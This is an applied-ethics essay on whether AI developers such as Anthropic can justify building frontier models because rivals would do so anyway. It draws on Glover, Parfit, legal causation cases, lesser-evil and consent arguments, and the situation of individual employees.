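The weakest version of the excuse is that an act makes no difference because someone else would do exactly the same thing. In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, Glover (1975) observes that this reasoning would also excuse a hired killer or a police torturer, since somebody will always take those jobs.

Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's plate. A week later they feel guilty about doing it again, until one notices that every plate holds a hundred beans and nobody would miss just one. This time each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers lose the same 10,000 beans as before, but now every bandit can say that he harmed no one noticeably. Glover concludes that when harm comes in degrees, each person is responsible for his fraction of it, even if he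 spreads it among so many people that none of them notices.

*Making No Difference* (2019), a set of Pomona College course notes, includes a student's objection that this proves too little. Everyone in Los Angeles adds slightly to the air pollution, but that hardly shows that each of them is doing wrong. The objection is fair for drivers, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so each company's share of the risk is large.

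Glover has much sympathy with consequentialism, and his main reply to the weapons scientist is that the decision changes more than who gets the job. A scientist who refuses can do more useful research and campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. His refusal may also make such work slightly less respectable among his colleagues. If he takes the job and plans to do it badly, he must deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

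These effects don't always favour refusing. Glover allows that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job. But he thinks a famous person's refusal can matter a great deal, and gives Bertrand Russell as an example. Williams similarly dismisses the danger that others will copy George, because George isn't a public figure. Anthropic is well known, so its actions and its excuses for them will influence people whose safeguards are worse.

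Glover also gives the best consequentialist answer to Williams. Alexander Solzhenitsyn said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person lets the lie come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover admires people who live like that, but objects that others will probably suffer so that they can keep their hands clean. If Jim refused to shoot because he couldn't bring himself to do it, we would think a fine trait had too strong a hold on him. If he explained that he had read Williams and wanted to keep his integrity, even though nineteen people he could have saved would die, we would think much less of him.

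This is a strong reply when the nineteen people are standing against a wall. It is weaker against someone who refuses to build dangerous AI, because the number of lives that building it would save is only an estimate, and with plausible inputs that estimate is negative. Someone who won't endanger everyone based on such an estimate doesn't seem vain.

### Harming people together

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) takes counterfactuals as seriously as any defender of Anthropic does. In one example, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and it takes four people standing on a platform to lift them out. A fifth person could join the four or save ten other people alone. He should save the ten, because the four will save the miners without him, even though joining them would let him claim a fifth of the credit, or twenty lives. Safety researchers choosing between a well-staffed developer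 and a neglected problem elsewhere are in the same position.

However, Parfit thinks it is a mistake to look only at the effects of each act by itself. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If that excused them, he would be dead and nobody would have done anything wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself.

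Parfit also describes a case much closer to the careful developer's. One man has poisoned you, and you will die painfully within minutes. A second man can save someone else's life, but only by doing something that will kill you at once and painlessly. Parfit thinks the second man should do it. In his view, the second man isn't part of a group that harms you, because such a group includes only the people who would have had to act differently to prevent the harm, and the poisoner could have prevented it alone.

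By that test, a frontier developer is outside the harmful group only if the world would be safe with that developer still building and all the others stopped. Anthropic's own warnings about its technology rule that out.

These arguments don't defeat the case for a developer that really does lower the total risk. Neither of Parfit's two gunmen alone changes the outcome, whereas such a developer makes the harm less likely, which counts in its favour on Parfit's own way of measuring benefits. But Parfit adds that people who have chosen the best act available to them alone may still have failed to do what they ought. They should also have asked whether they belonged to a group that could do better together, and if they could have persuaded the others, they ought to have done so. Working for a joint slowdown would therefore be part of what makes Anthropic's position defensible.

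### What courts make of "it would have happened anyway"

Judges have long faced this problem. To win damages for negligence, a victim must usually show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. Applied strictly, this but-for test would let both of Parfit's gunmen off.

Courts have refused to apply it strictly in cases like that. In 1920 the Supreme Court of Minnesota heard a case in which a railway's fire had merged with others before burning a man's property. The court held that the railway could be liable if its fire was a substantial factor in the damage, even if the other fires might have done the same damage alone.

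A harder case arose when several British workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after more than one employer had negligently exposed them to the dust. Doctors couldn't tell whose dust had started the cancer, so each employer could say it was probably someone else's, and under the ordinary test every worker would have lost. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. In 2006 the Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the damages, but within three months Parliament made each one liable for the full damages for mesothelioma.

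These are exceptions, and courts keep them narrow. *Fairchild* also dealt with a gap in the evidence, which is different from knowing that the harm was coming anyway. But the ordinary test is relevant to AI developers too. Under that test, courts compare what the employer did with what would have happened if the same employer had taken proper care. An employer can't normally defend itself by saying that if it had closed, its workers would have gone to a dustier factory. The survival argument rests on that kind of comparison, since its baseline is the developer's absence. It leaves out the question a court would ask first, which is what would have happened if the developer had taken proper care.

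### Choosing the lesser evil

People who reject consequentialism usually still allow someone to do harm to prevent a much greater harm. The usual conditions are that the threat is real and that no milder act would prevent it. For example, a hiker caught in a blizzard may break into an empty cabin, but owes the owner for the damage to the door.

Careless rivals exist, so Anthropic can point to a real threat. But unlike a hiker who can see the blizzard, Anthropic is predicting that its rivals would gain power without it and then cause a catastrophe that Anthropic would have avoided.

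The other two conditions are harder to meet. In the worked example, Anthropic's own systems cause a catastrophe in 3.75% of cases, and its effect on the race adds another two percentage points, so Anthropic creates 5.75 points of risk. It also prevents 8.25 points, because its rivals' systems cause a catastrophe in 21.75% of cases instead of 30%. The table shows the same calculation for the milder options, using the earlier assumptions about them.

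| Choice | Risk the firm creates | Risk it prevents | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 5.75 points | 8.25 points | 2.5 points |
| Following | 2 points | 3.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Safety research only | 0 points | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |

Going by the last column, a consequentialist would choose racing. Someone who thinks it worse to cause a catastrophe than to fail to prevent one would notice that racing creates nearly three times as much risk as following, for another 0.6 points of benefit. Racing prevents only about 1.4 times as much risk as it creates, which is like killing ten people to save fourteen, whereas Jim would save nineteen by killing one. With the favourable inputs, and assuming the same 30% risk without the firm, the ratio rises only to about 2.6.

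Anyone who justifies a harm as the lesser evil should also not have helped to cause the emergency. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, which many states have drawn on, restricts the lesser-evil defence for people who recklessly or negligently created the emergency. A developer that has spent years speeding up a race is poorly placed to argue that the race forced its choice.

Anthropic has one good reply to the comparison with a surgeon who kills a healthy patient to save strangers. If Anthropic lowers the total risk, it lowers it for practically everyone, including the people it endangers, so it isn't sacrificing some people for others. Many people who would condemn the surgeon accept harming someone for a much smaller net benefit when that person would otherwise have faced something worse.

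### Who agreed to it

A bet can be good for everyone without everyone having agreed to it. In Williams's story, the men against the wall understand the offer and beg Jim to accept. Their plea is a large part of what makes shooting one of them bearable, and the people put at risk by AI have made no similar request.

Suppose an operation would cut a patient's chance of dying from 30% to 27.5%. If she is unconscious and there is no time to wait, a surgeon may operate on the assumption that she would want it, but if she is awake, he has to ask her, and she may refuse because she doubts his figures. The public is like the awake patient. People can't be asked one at a time, but their governments can be, and there has been time to ask them, since developers began describing the danger several years ago.

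What people would agree to also depends on their alternatives. If they could choose only between a careful developer and a reckless one, nearly everyone would choose the careful one. But Carlsmith thinks that even an entirely selfish person would probably do better if everybody delayed superintelligence by at least a few years to learn how to make it safe. So someone could prefer Anthropic to its rivals without agreeing to what Anthropic is doing.

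Requiring every person on earth to consent to a risk would be unreasonable. It would ban driving and air travel, which endanger people who never agreed to it. But legislatures decide how much danger drivers and airlines may impose, and anyone injured can go to court. Someone with recognised authority has weighed the risk, and the people exposed to it have some means of changing the decision.

Suppose instead that a private laboratory releases a mild contagious virus because it would protect people against a deadly one that a careless laboratory might let out. Even if its scientists had estimated the harms and benefits correctly, most people would say the decision wasn't theirs to make. They would want someone outside the laboratory to check the estimates, and they would worry that other laboratories would do the same on the strength of their own favourable estimates.

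In 1884, an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating a dying cabin boy. Lord Coleridge raised a similar worry, that a defence of necessity would let the person who benefited from it decide whether the necessity existed.

A developer can answer that elected governments know what it is doing and have not stopped it. This answer carries some weight, and more if the developer has asked for rules and accepts them when they come. But a government can fail to ban something without approving it, and most of the people at risk don't vote in the United States. Anthropic's leaked bill, which would have made dangerous models hard to block, weakened its claim to be seeking government authorization, though Amodei's later proposal for a power to stop training and release strengthened that claim.

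Carlsmith thinks no private company should be able to impose this kind of risk on everyone. His objection is about authority, so a more favourable estimate of Anthropic's effect wouldn't answer it. He supports an effort to make sure that no company is ever in that position.

### A dispute about Bob

The same disagreement came up in an online debate about whether Anthropic should stop. One participant argued that if several people are planning to murder Bob, you still may not try to murder him yourself, even with a method that is slightly less likely to work. He considered racing to build something that could cause extinction just as clearly forbidden. He compared people who call AI inevitable to a general who says war is inevitable and so never takes responsibility for starting one.

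His opponent replied that the ban on murder works because almost everyone accepts it, whereas the other developers would carry on if Anthropic stopped. He also disliked the idea of one country giving up its nuclear weapons while hostile countries kept theirs. He said that if you don't kill someone, that person lives, but if Anthropic doesn't build advanced AI, someone else may build it and everyone may die anyway. He was defending only the idea that some plan of this kind could be good, not everything Anthropic does, and he thought Anthropic had sped up AI development.

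The first participant pointed out that Bob, too, would die anyway. He also argued that withdrawal would do some good, because a company that gave up billions of dollars for fear of causing extinction would alarm the public and its rivals' staff. Finally, he argued that his rule leads to better results, because people can't work out all the consequences of what they do and so do better with firm limits, especially when the stakes are high.

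The Bob example is a good answer to the claim that "it makes no difference", but it works less well against a developer that claims to reduce the danger. Someone who joined the plot to sabotage it would be helping Bob. But he would have to be confident of succeeding, and he would need a good reason for not simply calling the police. A developer that builds and sells powerful models while doubting that its own plan for controlling them is adequate has not shown that it is reducing the danger.

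The debate didn't settle the opponent's factual claim about rivals. Another participant had given up advancing AI about ten years earlier and still couldn't say how much difference it had made. Someone else guessed that if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, the most powerful systems might be delayed by five to ten years. If that is even roughly right, each company's withdrawal would be worth much more if it helped lead the others to withdraw than it would be alone.

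### Working there

An employee's decision is different from the company's. Carlsmith thinks some people are right to work at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful. He also thinks safety researchers he knows at Anthropic, such as Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, are right to work there.

He separates the question of whether a person's own work does more good than harm from the question of whether it is permissible to take part at all, even if the results are good. He doesn't argue the second question through. He is open about relying on a reasonably strong intuition that some of these people are acting rightly, but this gives little help to anyone with a different intuition. A reader complained that he had also overlooked the obvious alternative of working against such companies by campaigning for an international treaty.

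The person's role makes a large difference. In George's laboratory, a chemist who developed antidotes would be easier to defend than George, who would be making the weapons. The distinction is imperfect, because a good antidote can make a weapon safer to use, and safety research can make a model easier to sell. Still, people who study how Anthropic's models fail can often justify their work without the survival argument, while those who make the models more capable need it to be true of the company as a whole.

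Either kind of employee may hear that someone else will do the work if they don't. Chiodo (2026), in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, a course for Cambridge students, corrects this to "someone else might". He notes that the usual claim also logically implies that you must do the job if everybody else refuses it, which is absurd. The speaker has assumed that the work will get done, but it may not be. Few people have advanced mathematical skills, a new team may struggle to take over technical work that the old one refuses to explain, and a long enough delay can be as effective as a refusal. A specialist on a small team is harder to replace than a company with several close competitors, so an employee's refusal may have more effect in her workplace than her employer's would in the industry.

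Chiodo advises students to prepare before anyone asks them to do something they object to. Colleagues can agree that if one of them refuses a task on principle, none of the others will take it on. He also tells students to keep enough savings to be able to leave. Carlsmith similarly intends to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably quit Anthropic and could also afford to see its shares lose their value.
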